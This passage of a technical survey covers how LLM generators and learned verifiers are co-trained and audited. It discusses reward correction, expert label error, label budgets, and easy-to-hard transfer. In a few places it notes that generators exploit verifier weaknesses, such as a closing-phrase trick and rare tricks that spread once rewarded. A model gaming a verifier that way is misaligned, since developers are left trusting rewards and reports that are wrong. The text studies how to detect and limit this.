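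The estimate *r* then sets the weight of each solution in the generator's update. Accepted solutions get a weight of *r* and rejected ones get *r* − 1, so with *r* = 0.2 the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The program accepts 80% of correct solutions and rejects 20%, so a correct solution's average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong solutions get −0.8. On average, the accepted correct solutions offset the wrongly rejected ones, and the generator improves by moving away from wrong solutions.

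Cai and colleagues tested four models on six mathematics benchmarks. The weighted method raised average first-attempt accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points compared with the program's uncorrected rewards. Rechecking without the weights lowered the average on three of the four models. The weighted method also worked when the chance of a false rejection depended on the answer's format.

Some of the gain may come from the weighting itself. GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel the correction, so Cai and colleagues bypass it. As a result, a group of solutions that are all rejected provides a training signal, which it would not under GRPO. In another test, the actual false-reject rate was 20%, and using any assumed rate from 10% to 30% made little difference.

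For a co-trained verifier, the bigger problem is that appeals reveal only false rejections. The method assumes that false acceptances are negligible, which is reasonable for an exact-match program but not for a learned verifier whose weaknesses the generator can exploit. A developer could sample *accepted* solutions in the same way, but someone outside the generator-verifier pair would have to recheck them, because TinyV is a learned model and makes errors too.

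### How often experts are wrong

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges, most of them former olympiad contestants, grade 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If the judges made mistakes independently, each was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not prevent them. The true error rate may be higher than 5%, because two judges who overlook the same subtle error will agree.

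A 5% error rate in expert labels can more than double the false-accept rate that an audit measures for a good verifier. Suppose 1,200 of 2,000 solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of those and 5% of the 800 wrong ones. If experts mislabel 5% of each kind, they label 820 solutions wrong, of which 760 are wrong and 60 are correct. The verifier accepted 38 of the 760 and 57 of the 60, so its measured false-accept rate is 95 / 820, or about 12%, when the true rate is 5%.

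More graders can fix much of this. If two experts label each solution, a third settles disagreements, and each independently makes mistakes 5% of the time, the final labels are wrong 0.7% of the time. The measured false-accept rate would then be about 6%. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of automated grading for university-level proofs, used this design where possible and took 48 evaluators more than 1,000 hours.

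Experts agree less about why a solution fails than about whether it fails. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, several people graded the same answers to 43 questions. They agreed on whether the end result was correct in 93.7% of comparisons, but on whether the answer contained incorrect logic in only 66.7%. The benchmark's usual graders know their own questions better and would probably agree more often. Still, auditing the verifier's critiques is likely to require more graders per solution than auditing its verdicts.

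Telling graders where to look also helps. Referees in *First Proof* found that AI solutions often explained routine steps in detail but rushed through the hardest ones, sometimes citing only "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. A grader who reads quickly and trusts the careful passages could easily miss these faults, and a learned verifier might miss them too.

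AI assistance makes grading faster but can make graders less independent. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts could consult an AI-generated judgment before choosing a grade. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their human judges o4-mini's summary of possible problems, without a final verdict, and the judges reported that it helped them find errors. The judges' agreement with o4-mini did not change significantly after they began seeing the summaries, which Dekoninck and colleagues took as a sign of no bias. But they left the summaries out of experiments in which a model judge selected the proofs. Audits call for the same caution, because graders who see the verifier's objections may miss the errors it missed.

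Some supposedly human label sets come mostly from a model. In the code-quality test described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 cases, and a model calibrated against them scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

### Reusing an audit and finding rare failures

An audit set loses its value when developers keep using it to make decisions. Suppose 20 checkpoints of a verifier all have a true false-accept rate of 5%, and an audit tests each on 456 wrong solutions. By chance alone, the lowest estimate will typically be about 3%. A developer who picks that checkpoint will think the verifier has improved. One remedy is to use one set of labels to choose the checkpoint and a second, unused set to measure its error rate.

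Random samples also miss rare failures. If a trick appears in 1% of accepted solutions, labeling 300 of them at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it appears in 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 labels. A trick that rare can still spread quickly once training rewards it, so it is worth also checking suspicious outputs, such as high-scoring solutions to problems the generator used to fail, solutions that a second verifier rejects, and solutions containing phrases that have suddenly become common.

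Suppose a developer flags 200 of 10,000 accepted solutions as suspicious. Experts label 100 of the flagged solutions and find 30 wrong, then label 200 of the other 9,800 and find two wrong. Scaling up each group separately gives an estimated 60 wrong solutions among the flagged ones and 98 among the rest, or 1.6% overall. Most of these errors are in unflagged solutions, so targeted checks cannot replace the random sample. Pooling the labels would give an error share of 32 / 300, or 11%, which is far too high because flagged solutions are overrepresented in the sample.

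These calculations work when the developer fixes the sampling plan in advance. If auditors find a mistake and then look for more like it, the standard formulas may no longer apply. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on PPI for AI evaluation assumes a fixed plan, though some recent methods allow the choice of what to label to depend on earlier results. A simpler solution is to leave the findings of the follow-up search out of the estimated error rate.

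Filters that save experts' time can create a similar gap. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that removes invalid solutions before experts see them, while trying to keep the valid ones. Experts who review only what remains can find invalid solutions that the system missed, but they never see the valid ones it removed. To estimate that error, the developer also has to send them a random sample of the discarded solutions.

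## How much external signal is needed?

An audit can show that a verifier's errors are increasing, but the developer still has to estimate how many external labels would stop the increase. The number depends on how quickly uncorrected errors spread and how far a correction on one problem carries over to others.

### A threshold for keeping errors bounded

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Let *e*(*t*) be the verifier's error rate in round *t* on problems that have no anchor. It changes from round to round as

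*e*(*t* + 1) = *g*(1 − *aτ*)*e*(*t*) + *b*.

- *g* is the factor by which errors grow when the generator and verifier learn only from each other.
- *a* is the share of training problems that have an anchor.
- *τ* is transfer, the fraction of the correction that carries over from anchored problems to unanchored ones.
- *b* is the new error that enters each round, for instance when the generator starts making a new kind of mistake.

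The error rate stays bounded only if *g*(1 − *aτ*) is below 1, or equivalently if *aτ* exceeds 1 − 1/*g*. With *g* = 1.25, the threshold is 0.2, so the anchored share *a* must exceed 20% at full transfer (*τ* = 1) and 40% at half transfer (*τ* = 0.5). At *τ* = 0.15, no share is large enough, because *aτ* cannot exceed 0.15.

The table starts from an error rate of 5% and adds one percentage point of new error per round.

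| Anchored share | Transfer | Error growth factor | Error after 10 rounds | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.125 | 34% | Keeps growing |
| 30% | 1 | 0.875 | 7% | 8% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1.063 | 23% | Keeps growing |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.938 | 10% | 16% |
| 100% | 0.15 | 1.063 | 23% | Keeps growing |

A bounded error rate can still be high. In the long run it settles at *b* / (1 − *g*(1 − *aτ*)), so holding it at 5% in this example requires *aτ* = 0.36. That means anchoring 36% of problems at full transfer or 72% at half transfer, well above the minimum needed to keep the error rate bounded.

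The threshold also depends heavily on *g*. At full transfer, it is 9% for *g* = 1.1 and 33% for *g* = 1.5. The closing-phrase trick described earlier initially gained on honest outputs by a factor of 1.67 per round, which would put the threshold at 40%. If *g* is below 1, errors shrink without any anchor, as may have happened in the CoVerRL runs without labels.

This simple model does not cap error rates at 100% or allow different errors to grow at different speeds. It also holds *g* fixed as the anchored share rises. Fewer pseudo-labels should mean less mutual reinforcement, so the last row is probably too pessimistic.

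### A thousand labelled problems and many unlabelled ones

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, only some of which had known answers. Their simplest mixtures used the known answer where there was one and otherwise a signal from the model itself, such as a majority vote. These mixtures hardly improved on training with the labelled problems alone. Training on 1,000 labelled problems gave an average accuracy of 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems raised this by 0.6 points when the reward favoured confident outputs, and lowered it slightly when the reward came from a majority vote.

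Their own method, TraPO, trains on an unlabelled problem only if the model's progress on it resembles its progress on labelled ones. On each pass through the data, TraPO records every problem's pass rate, which is the share of the model's eight solutions that match the answer key or, for an unlabelled problem, the majority answer. It computes the cosine similarity between each unlabelled problem's sequence of pass rates and the average sequence for labelled problems. It keeps the most similar tenth of the unlabelled problems, plus any others above a fixed similarity threshold.

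Suppose the average pass rate on labelled problems goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. An unlabelled problem that goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 rises in the same proportion and gets the maximum similarity of 1, while one that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2 gets 0.71. A problem that stays at 0.9 throughout gets 0.93, so a wrong answer that the model has produced consistently from the start can look reliable. The measure is still informative on average. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, the most similar tenth of unlabelled problems outperformed the least similar tenth by over 40%.

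| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.0% |
| 45,000 unlabelled, best method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% |

A fair reading of the mathematics results is that the larger TraPO run, with 4,000 labels, matched full supervision with 45,000. The paper claims that TraPO won on all benchmarks, but its results show TraPO behind on AIME 2024 and AMC and level on Minerva. TraPO's average lead of 0.1 points is also smaller than the variation of about 0.4 points across three runs of the smaller configuration. On three tests outside mathematics, TraPO had a clearer lead, at 59.7% against 57.3%.

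Much of this reduction in labels is possible without the unlabelled problems. Training on 1,000 labelled problems alone produced 77% of the improvement from training on 45,000, and training on 4,000 alone produced 91%. TraPO added most of the remaining improvement.

Yang and colleagues also varied the labelled share and the total number of problems.

| Problems in total | 12.5% labelled | 25% labelled | 50% labelled |
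|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.7% | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| 2,000 | 40.7% | 41.0% | 41.5% |
| 4,000 | 41.7% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| 16,000 | 44.1% | 45.6% | 45.9% |

There is no sign of a tipping point between labelled shares of 12.5% and 50%. With the number of labels fixed at 500, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 41.0% to 41.7% as the number of unlabelled problems grew from 500 to 1,500 to 3,500. If accuracy depended only on the labelled share, adding unlabelled problems should have lowered it.

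Without the filter, the same dilution can hurt performance. In another test, the unlabelled problems came from outside mathematics. Training on 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled problems with plain majority voting reached 35.2% on the mathematics benchmarks, about four points below training on 1,000 labelled problems alone. TraPO reached 41.0% with the same mixed data.

### A few human examples in self-play

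Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, used human data in a system that writes its own questions. In their method, R-Few, a Challenger writes questions and a Solver answers them, with both starting from the same base model. The Solver's majority answer serves as the label for each new question. If a share *p* of its answers match the majority, the Challenger earns

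1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when half the answers match, so it favours questions at the edge of the Solver's ability. Those are also questions on which a majority vote is less trustworthy than on easy ones.

The Challenger gets zero to five human questions as examples each time it writes a new question. The Solver trains on human and synthetic questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones. The human questions are a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web.

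The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. R-Zero, the earlier self-play method that R-Few extends, uses no human questions. SPICE, also a self-play method, takes its questions and answers from a collection of documents.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
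| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the smaller model, R-Few used 5% of the human data and closed about two-fifths of the gap between R-Zero and General-Reasoner, which trained on all of it. On the larger model, R-Few finished 0.7 points ahead of General-Reasoner. That lead comes entirely from AMC, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8, and the two are almost level without it. SPICE did better than R-Few on the smaller model, which suggests that answers taken from documents can partly replace human labels.

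The human questions may not account for the whole improvement over R-Zero. On the larger model, R-Few averages 71.0 on the five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.6 for R-Zero. Removing the selection of middling questions lowered R-Few's average to 69.1, and so did removing a warm-up stage that taught the Challenger the required format. Yu and colleagues do not report results for a version that keeps both features but drops the human questions.

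Yu and colleagues analyzed how the questions drifted. Under R-Zero, a measure of word-pair variety fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then rose again, but only because the questions had become much longer. Under R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable. To measure difficulty, Yu and colleagues checked Qwen3-8B-Base's answers to questions from different stages of training against Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. Questions became harder under both methods, though R-Zero's did so largely by becoming longer.

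None of these measurements shows whether the majority-vote labels stayed correct. Comparing the labels with Gemini's answers would have given at least a rough estimate. The analysis is good evidence that a few human examples keep a question writer from degenerating, but it provides little evidence about drift in judgments of correctness.

### Which pseudo-labels to trust

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, argue that TraPO discards too much usable data. They found that it used only about 12.3% of the unlabelled problems with reliable pseudo-labels, because progress on a single problem often fluctuates even when its majority answer is right.

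GeoMin uses the generator's activations at the end of each solution. During training, the activations for correct and incorrect solutions come to point in different directions. GeoMin uses the labelled problems to estimate the typical direction for each class and how tightly the class clusters around it. An unlabelled problem scores highly if the solutions that reach the majority answer resemble correct labelled solutions and the others resemble incorrect ones. A statistical model then divides the problems into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and GeoMin trains the generator on the high-scoring group.

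This amounts to a small verifier anchored on the labelled problems. GeoMin updates it at every step, using only labelled solutions, because the activations shift as the generator learns. GeoMin also has to start with labelled problems alone, since the untrained model's activations do not separate the two classes. Zhu and colleagues report an F1 score of 89.0% for the selection, so it made few errors of either kind. They also report that GeoMin, with 10% of the labels, was 4.1 points more accurate than the strongest competing method and also more accurate than full supervision.

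### Which labels to buy

TraPO and GeoMin take the labelled problems as given. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose which problems to label during training. It measures a label's value by how much the label would change the generator's update. For each problem, it computes the GRPO advantages of all the solutions twice, once using the true answer and once using the majority answer, and takes the distance between the two lists.

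The divisor problem shows what this measure rewards. Suppose five of eight solutions answer 6, which is wrong.

| The other three solutions | Effect of the true label | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All answer 24 | Reverses the update completely | 5.7 |
| One answers 24, two give other wrong answers | Mostly reverses the update | 4.9 |
| None answers 24 | Cancels a harmful update but rewards nothing | 2.8 |

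If the majority answer had been right, the distance would be zero and the label would have made no difference. Labels are therefore most useful on problems where the majority is wrong and a sizeable minority is right.

The system cannot compute this distance before it has the label, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict it from the generator's activations, the lengths of the solutions and the spread of answers. One classifier picks out problems whose majority answer is probably right, and the system keeps their pseudo-labels. The other ranks the remaining problems by expected distance, and the system requests labels for those at the top and drops the rest. These labels also help train the classifiers for the next round.

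They tested this on three Qwen3 base models, with a budget to label 20% of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Labels | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by true distance | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
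| 100% | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labels for a fifth of the problems gave no benefit. CARE recovered 55% to 88% of the gap between no labels and full labels. On the smallest model, a 40% label budget matched full supervision.

CARE even beat selection by the true distance, which no real system would know. This is probably because selection by true distance kept the majority label for all the other problems, whereas CARE dropped most of the doubtful ones. Several of the other strategies also improved when Wang and colleagues discarded the pseudo-labels and trained on the bought labels alone. In a separate test, they used the answer key only to remove wrong pseudo-labels, which was enough to prevent collapse.

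In the threshold model, buying labels raises *a*, while discarding bad pseudo-labels lowers *g*. If a filter reduced *g* from 1.25 to 1.1, the required share at full transfer would fall from 20% to 9%. Filtering may be the cheapest way to reduce the number of labels needed, although a filter that discards everything difficult would leave the generator with little to learn.

A developer can also decide what to label before training starts. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranks unlabelled problems by the model's uncertainty and gets labels for a few problems spread across the ranking. These labels show where the model's answers become unreliable. The system uses them to decide which problems to exclude, which to train on with pseudo-labels and which to send to annotators.

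### What the percentages count

These percentages have different denominators, so it would be a mistake to compare them directly.

| Method | Labels | Percentage | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraPO | 4,000 | About 10% | The 45,000 problems in the fully supervised run |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 25% | The 16,000 problems in its own run |
| R-Few | About 2,300 or 11,600 | 1% or 5% | A human data set, leaving out the synthetic questions |
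| CARE | Up to about 3,400 per pass | 20% | The problems in each pass through the data |

CARE makes two passes and can choose different problems each time, so its budget, as defined, could require labels for up to 40% of the distinct problems. *DE-Venus* reports beating full supervision with 57.9% of the training data and 29.3% annotations. If the 29.3% is a share of the full data set, about half of the problems used in training had labels. If it is a share of the reduced set, 17% of the full data set had labels.

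Label budgets don't count every label. Yang and colleagues used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint of every TraPO run, including the runs described as unsupervised. Choosing checkpoints this way is a form of external signal, and it can hide a collapse late in training.

More importantly, **most of these experiments do not train a learned verifier that judges individual solutions**. TraPO and R-Few anchor the generator's reward. GeoMin and CARE fit small classifiers to trusted labels, but use the classifiers to decide which majority answers to accept. A result such as "10% of labels is enough" is therefore a measure of how many labels a generator needed under a particular filter, not an estimate of the share that would keep a co-trained verifier accurate.

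The cost of labelling also depends on whether the developer can reuse the external signal. A known answer can be used to check every solution to its problem, so 1,000 answers are enough to label 160,000 solutions over 20 rounds of eight solutions per problem, at almost no extra cost. Each new proof needs its own expert grade, so labelling 160,000 proofs would take 160,000 grades, and the developer has to budget by the number of grades rather than the number of problems.

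### Learning from an expert's corrections

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of this more demanding case. A verifier reads a problem and a worked solution, and either points to the first wrong step or approves every step. An expert, called the oracle, then gives the correct verdict, and the verifier learns from it. This requires one oracle call per new solution. The solutions can arrive in any order and can depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts, so the guarantees hold even if future solutions don't resemble past ones.

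The theory separates *soundness errors* (false accepts) from *completeness errors* (false rejects). To see the trade-off between them, suppose the expert follows one of 1,024 possible rules and the verifier has the full list. After each verdict, the verifier crosses off the rules that disagree with the expert. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

| When the verifier accepts a step | Most false accepts | Most false rejects |
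|---|---|---|
| Every remaining rule accepts it | 0 | 1,023 |
| Fewer than 32 remaining rules object; after one false accept, every rule must agree | 1 | 61 |
| Most remaining rules accept it | 10 mistakes in total, of either kind | |

If the verifier follows the majority of the remaining rules, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it can make at most ten mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step might eliminate only one rule per mistake, so it can make up to 1,023 false rejects. Allowing one false accept lowers that maximum to 61. Balcan and colleagues derive the exact trade-off between false accepts and false rejects for any set of possible verifiers, and show that one extra false accept can prevent arbitrarily many false rejects.

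A limit on the number of mistakes a verifier can make also limits the number of labels needed to reach a given error rate. A verifier that can make at most ten mistakes will average an error rate of 1% or less over 1,000 labelled steps, whatever the generator does. If the limit is 62 mistakes, the same guarantee takes 6,200 labelled steps, and if it is 1,023, it takes 102,300. Requiring a perfectly sound verifier can therefore take a very large number of labels. Balcan and colleagues cite a similar result for solutions drawn from a fixed distribution, where the number of examples needed for perfect soundness grows in proportion to the number of possible verifiers.

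They put more weight on soundness because a system that builds a solution step by step can generate another candidate step after a false reject. Suppose a weak generator proposes a correct next step 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong steps and 95% of correct ones. About 9% of accepted steps are then wrong, and only 16% of 20-step solutions are correct throughout. With no false accepts, every completed solution would be correct.

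False rejects are harmless only in that ideal case. If the verifier accepted half of the correct steps instead of 95%, the share of accepted steps that are wrong would rise from 9% to 15%, because each extra attempt is another chance to accept a wrong step.

### Why labels on the pair's own outputs are worth more

A developer could instead use behaviour cloning, which means recording an expert working with the generator and training the verifier to imitate the record. Balcan and colleagues prove that, with the same number of examples, this can produce a much higher rate of false accepts than correcting the verifier's own decisions does. The rate can be higher by a factor proportional to the verifier class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labelling patterns the class can produce.

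Their proof uses a generator that reacts to rejection. The expert always accepts a certain correct step, so the recordings show only what the generator writes after that step is accepted. The trained verifier wrongly rejects the step, and the generator responds with a new attempt that it almost never wrote for the expert and that contains a hidden error. The verifier has had no chance to learn about this error, so it accepts the attempt. With interactive training, the expert would have seen the new attempt and corrected the verdict.

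This worst-case construction shows only that recordings can be much worse. Earlier theoretical results showed that imitation could match interactive learning under certain conditions. Balcan and colleagues explain that those results count all errors together, which hides a shift from false accepts to false rejects.

Offline data can be enough in one special case, when each problem has only a few correct solutions and the developer has all of them. A program can then answer the verifier's queries by comparing each step with those solutions. This might work for a routine calculation, but most proofs have too many valid versions.

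The theory assumes an expert who never errs and whose judgments match some verifier that the system could learn. The generator can react to feedback, but its parameters stay fixed, and there are no pseudo-labels. The results therefore show which labels are worth collecting, but not the minimum anchored share that co-training needs.

### What decides the amount

Four things determine how many labels a developer needs: which solutions are labelled, how recent those solutions are, how well corrections transfer, and how accurate the verifier is at the start.

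The problems most worth labeling for a verifier differ from those most worth labeling for a majority vote. CARE's measure assigns no value to a true label when the majority answer is right, but the verifier may still be accepting some wrong solutions to that problem, which the answer key would reveal. A developer should therefore label solutions that the verifier has probably misjudged, especially ones it accepts. The choice of field also matters. When Yu and colleagues took their human examples from a single field, the benefit was usually greatest in that field, though mathematics examples also helped in other fields.

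Fresh labels cost little when there is an answer key, because a program can label new solutions in every round. With expert grades, the developer has to pay for each new batch. A developer with money for 2,000 grades will probably do better to spread them over the run than to spend them all on proofs from the first version of the generator.

Transfer limits how much labels can help, however many there are. In the threshold model, halving transfer doubles the required share, and if transfer falls below a certain level, more labels of the same kind cannot help. The developer then needs labels on the harder problems or a way to slow the growth of errors.

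The verifier's starting quality does not affect the threshold in the linear model, but it matters in practice because a weak model produces worse pseudo-labels. TraPO begins with a warm-up on labelled problems only. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, two passes of warm-up gave 39.2%, no better than training on the labelled problems alone, while eight passes gave 43.1%. Yang and colleagues also found that labelled data was less useful for choosing unlabelled problems on Llama-3.1-8B, which had gained less from supervised training.

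A developer can't look up *g* or *τ* for a new system, but can measure their combined effect in a pilot. The pilot could start several copies of the same checkpoint with anchored shares of 10%, 20% and 40%, and after each round audit the verifier on expert-labelled problems of the kind that will have no anchor. Suppose the false-accept rate starts at 5% and after five rounds is 9%, 6% and 5%, respectively. An audit of 456 wrong solutions measures each rate only to within about two points, so the developer could rule out the 10% share but could not tell the other two apart. The safer choice would be 40%, with further audits during the full run, because a short pilot would miss a late failure like the one in *Cooper*.

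## Does anchoring on easy problems protect judgments of hard ones?

Trusted labels take the least effort to obtain on easy problems, so developers tend to anchor the verifier there and hope the correction carries over to harder ones. The threshold model treated this carry-over as a single number, the transfer term. In practice, it depends on what makes the other problems hard and which of the verifier's abilities must transfer.

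### Three kinds of difficulty

A problem can be hard to solve, hard to check or hard to label. Factoring a 300-digit number is hard to solve, but anyone with a computer can check the factors by multiplying them. A long proof is hard to check because the reader has to follow every step, even if a routine method produced it. A problem is hard to label when the developer has no practical way to get a trustworthy verdict on a solution, as with open questions or proofs that only a few specialists could referee.

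A verifier that never sees the answer key may struggle to judge a solution to a competition problem, while a program with the key can label the solution's final answer immediately. To test whether training on easy problems transfers to hard ones, researchers therefore hide the hard problems' keys during training and use them only to measure the verifier's accuracy.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared seven measures of difficulty for exam questions, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. Models did worse on harder questions by every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another. Some anchors that are easy by one measure may therefore be hard by another, and evidence of transfer across school grades may not apply to longer arguments.

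### Ranking can carry over when calibration does not

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, whatever the problem. The table shows what happens when it judges 1,000 solutions.

| Solutions that are correct | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Acceptances that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 97% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
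| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The verifier is the same in every row. Its acceptances become less reliable only because harder problems produce more wrong solutions for it to accept by mistake. If it learned on easy problems that its acceptances are right 97% of the time and reports the same confidence on hard ones, it will be badly calibrated on the hard ones, even though its ability to rank correct solutions above wrong ones has not changed.

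The damage depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, and the verifier's Youden's index is 0.8 in every row, so training still favours correct solutions as long as the errors are random. But in the third row, half the accepted solutions would be wrong, which matters for a system that keeps them as training examples or stops searching once it finds one. The verifier would need a false-accept rate of about 0.3% instead of 10% for 97% of its acceptances in that row to be correct.

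If the verifier's error rates are exactly the same on hard problems as on easy ones, a developer can correct its confidence without labeling any hard problems. By the formula used to correct accept rates in an audit, an accept rate of 18% implies that 10% of the solutions are correct, so half the acceptances are right. But this estimate is very sensitive to the false-accept rate. If that rate is 15% on hard problems instead of 10%, the same accept rate means that only 4% of solutions are correct and only 20% of acceptances are right.

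### The early case for transfer

The main evidence that easy labels help on hard problems comes from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024). They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained evaluators, which play the verifier's role, on levels 1 to 3 and had them judge solutions at all levels. The generators also learned only from the easier levels.

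They added up the evaluator's scores for all the solutions that reached each answer and picked the answer with the highest total. This was more accurate than a majority vote, and the advantage was larger at levels 4 and 5. A similar test in programming used an evaluator trained only on introductory problems. When it picked from 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model, the share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 3.3% for a single sample to 10.7%. On the 100 competition-level problems, the number solved completely rose from zero to three.

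The results were weaker when the evaluator supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. In one set of runs, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on levels 4 and 5. The reported averages imply that about 260 of the 500 test problems were at the harder levels, so the gain there is about seven problems. Training on easy problems alone, with their known answers as the only reward, reached 14.1% on the harder levels.

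Adding hard problems could also do harm. In another set of runs, Sun and colleagues used a method that learns from pairs of better and worse solutions. Training on easy problems gave 16.0% on the hard levels. Adding hard problems scored only by the evaluator lowered this to 10.7%, below the 14.9% measured before reinforcement learning. A different training algorithm reached 16.0% with the same mixture of problems, so the evaluator was not always harmful, but it was unreliable enough that whether the hard problems helped depended on the algorithm.

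Like the TraPO runs, these runs used some outside signal in addition to the training labels. Sun and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels.

Hase and colleagues studied models that answer questions, not models that judge answers. Their measure of transfer, the *supervision gap recovered*, is

(*E* − *U*) / (*H* − *U*),

where *E*, *H* and *U* are accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions and on none. If these are 58%, 60% and 50%, easy training recovers 80% of the gap.

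Across science, trivia and mathematics questions, training on easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, but it recovered less as the examples got easier. In one test on college-level science and mathematics, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. In another test, which assumed that hard questions were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones, training on easy questions worked better than training on hard ones once the error rates reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones.

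Many of these results needed only eight or ten examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, rather than teaching it new skills. If the same is true of verifiers, easy anchors would help a verifier apply what it knows to hard problems but would not help it recognise an error it does not understand. The researchers could only test questions that people can label, and they warn that the results may not extend to questions that nobody can label.

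### How verifier accuracy changes with difficulty

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, compared two kinds of verifier built on the same base models. Their own verifier, ThinkPRM, writes out its reasoning before labelling each step. They trained it on 1,000 synthetic critiques, selected using about 8,000 step labels. The other kind scores each step directly and was trained on about 712,000 labels.

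ThinkPRM helped more than the direct scorer on harder problems (levels 3 to 5 in MATH and the upper three of four levels in a set of physics questions). It was trained only on mathematics, so the physics result suggests that a verifier's reasoning can transfer to a new field. But Khalifa and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers each verifier helped select, not the verifier's own error rates. The tests were also small, with 100 mathematics problems and 86 physics questions split between the levels. The training labels came from mathematics problems of every level, so the comparison shows the value of reasoning on hard problems but doesn't test whether labels from easy problems are enough.

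ThinkPRM was substantially worse when its training critiques were selected by whether the final verdict matched the answer key, ignoring the step labels, even with almost twice as many examples. An answer key for easy problems may therefore be a weaker anchor than step labels for the same problems. ThinkPRM's scores also tended to cluster near 0 or 1, which leaves little room to indicate greater doubt about a hard problem.

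Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured verifiers' errors directly in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of them requiring a proof or another open-ended answer, and 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

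Verifiers that had done reasonably well on ProcessBench did badly here. The task was to find the first error in a solution or report that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so it is low if either is low. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised step verifier, fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and the general model Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Llama's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed ones.

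In a separate task, the verifiers labelled every step. The false-accept rates below are calculated from the two averages that Pandit and colleagues report for each model.

| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% |

None of these models rejected more than 12% of correct steps. The weaker ones failed almost entirely by accepting incorrect steps, which is the more dangerous error for a training reward. Pandit and colleagues also observe that the verifiers' ranking roughly matches their ability to solve very hard problems, and suggest that a verifier may need some of that ability to catch errors.

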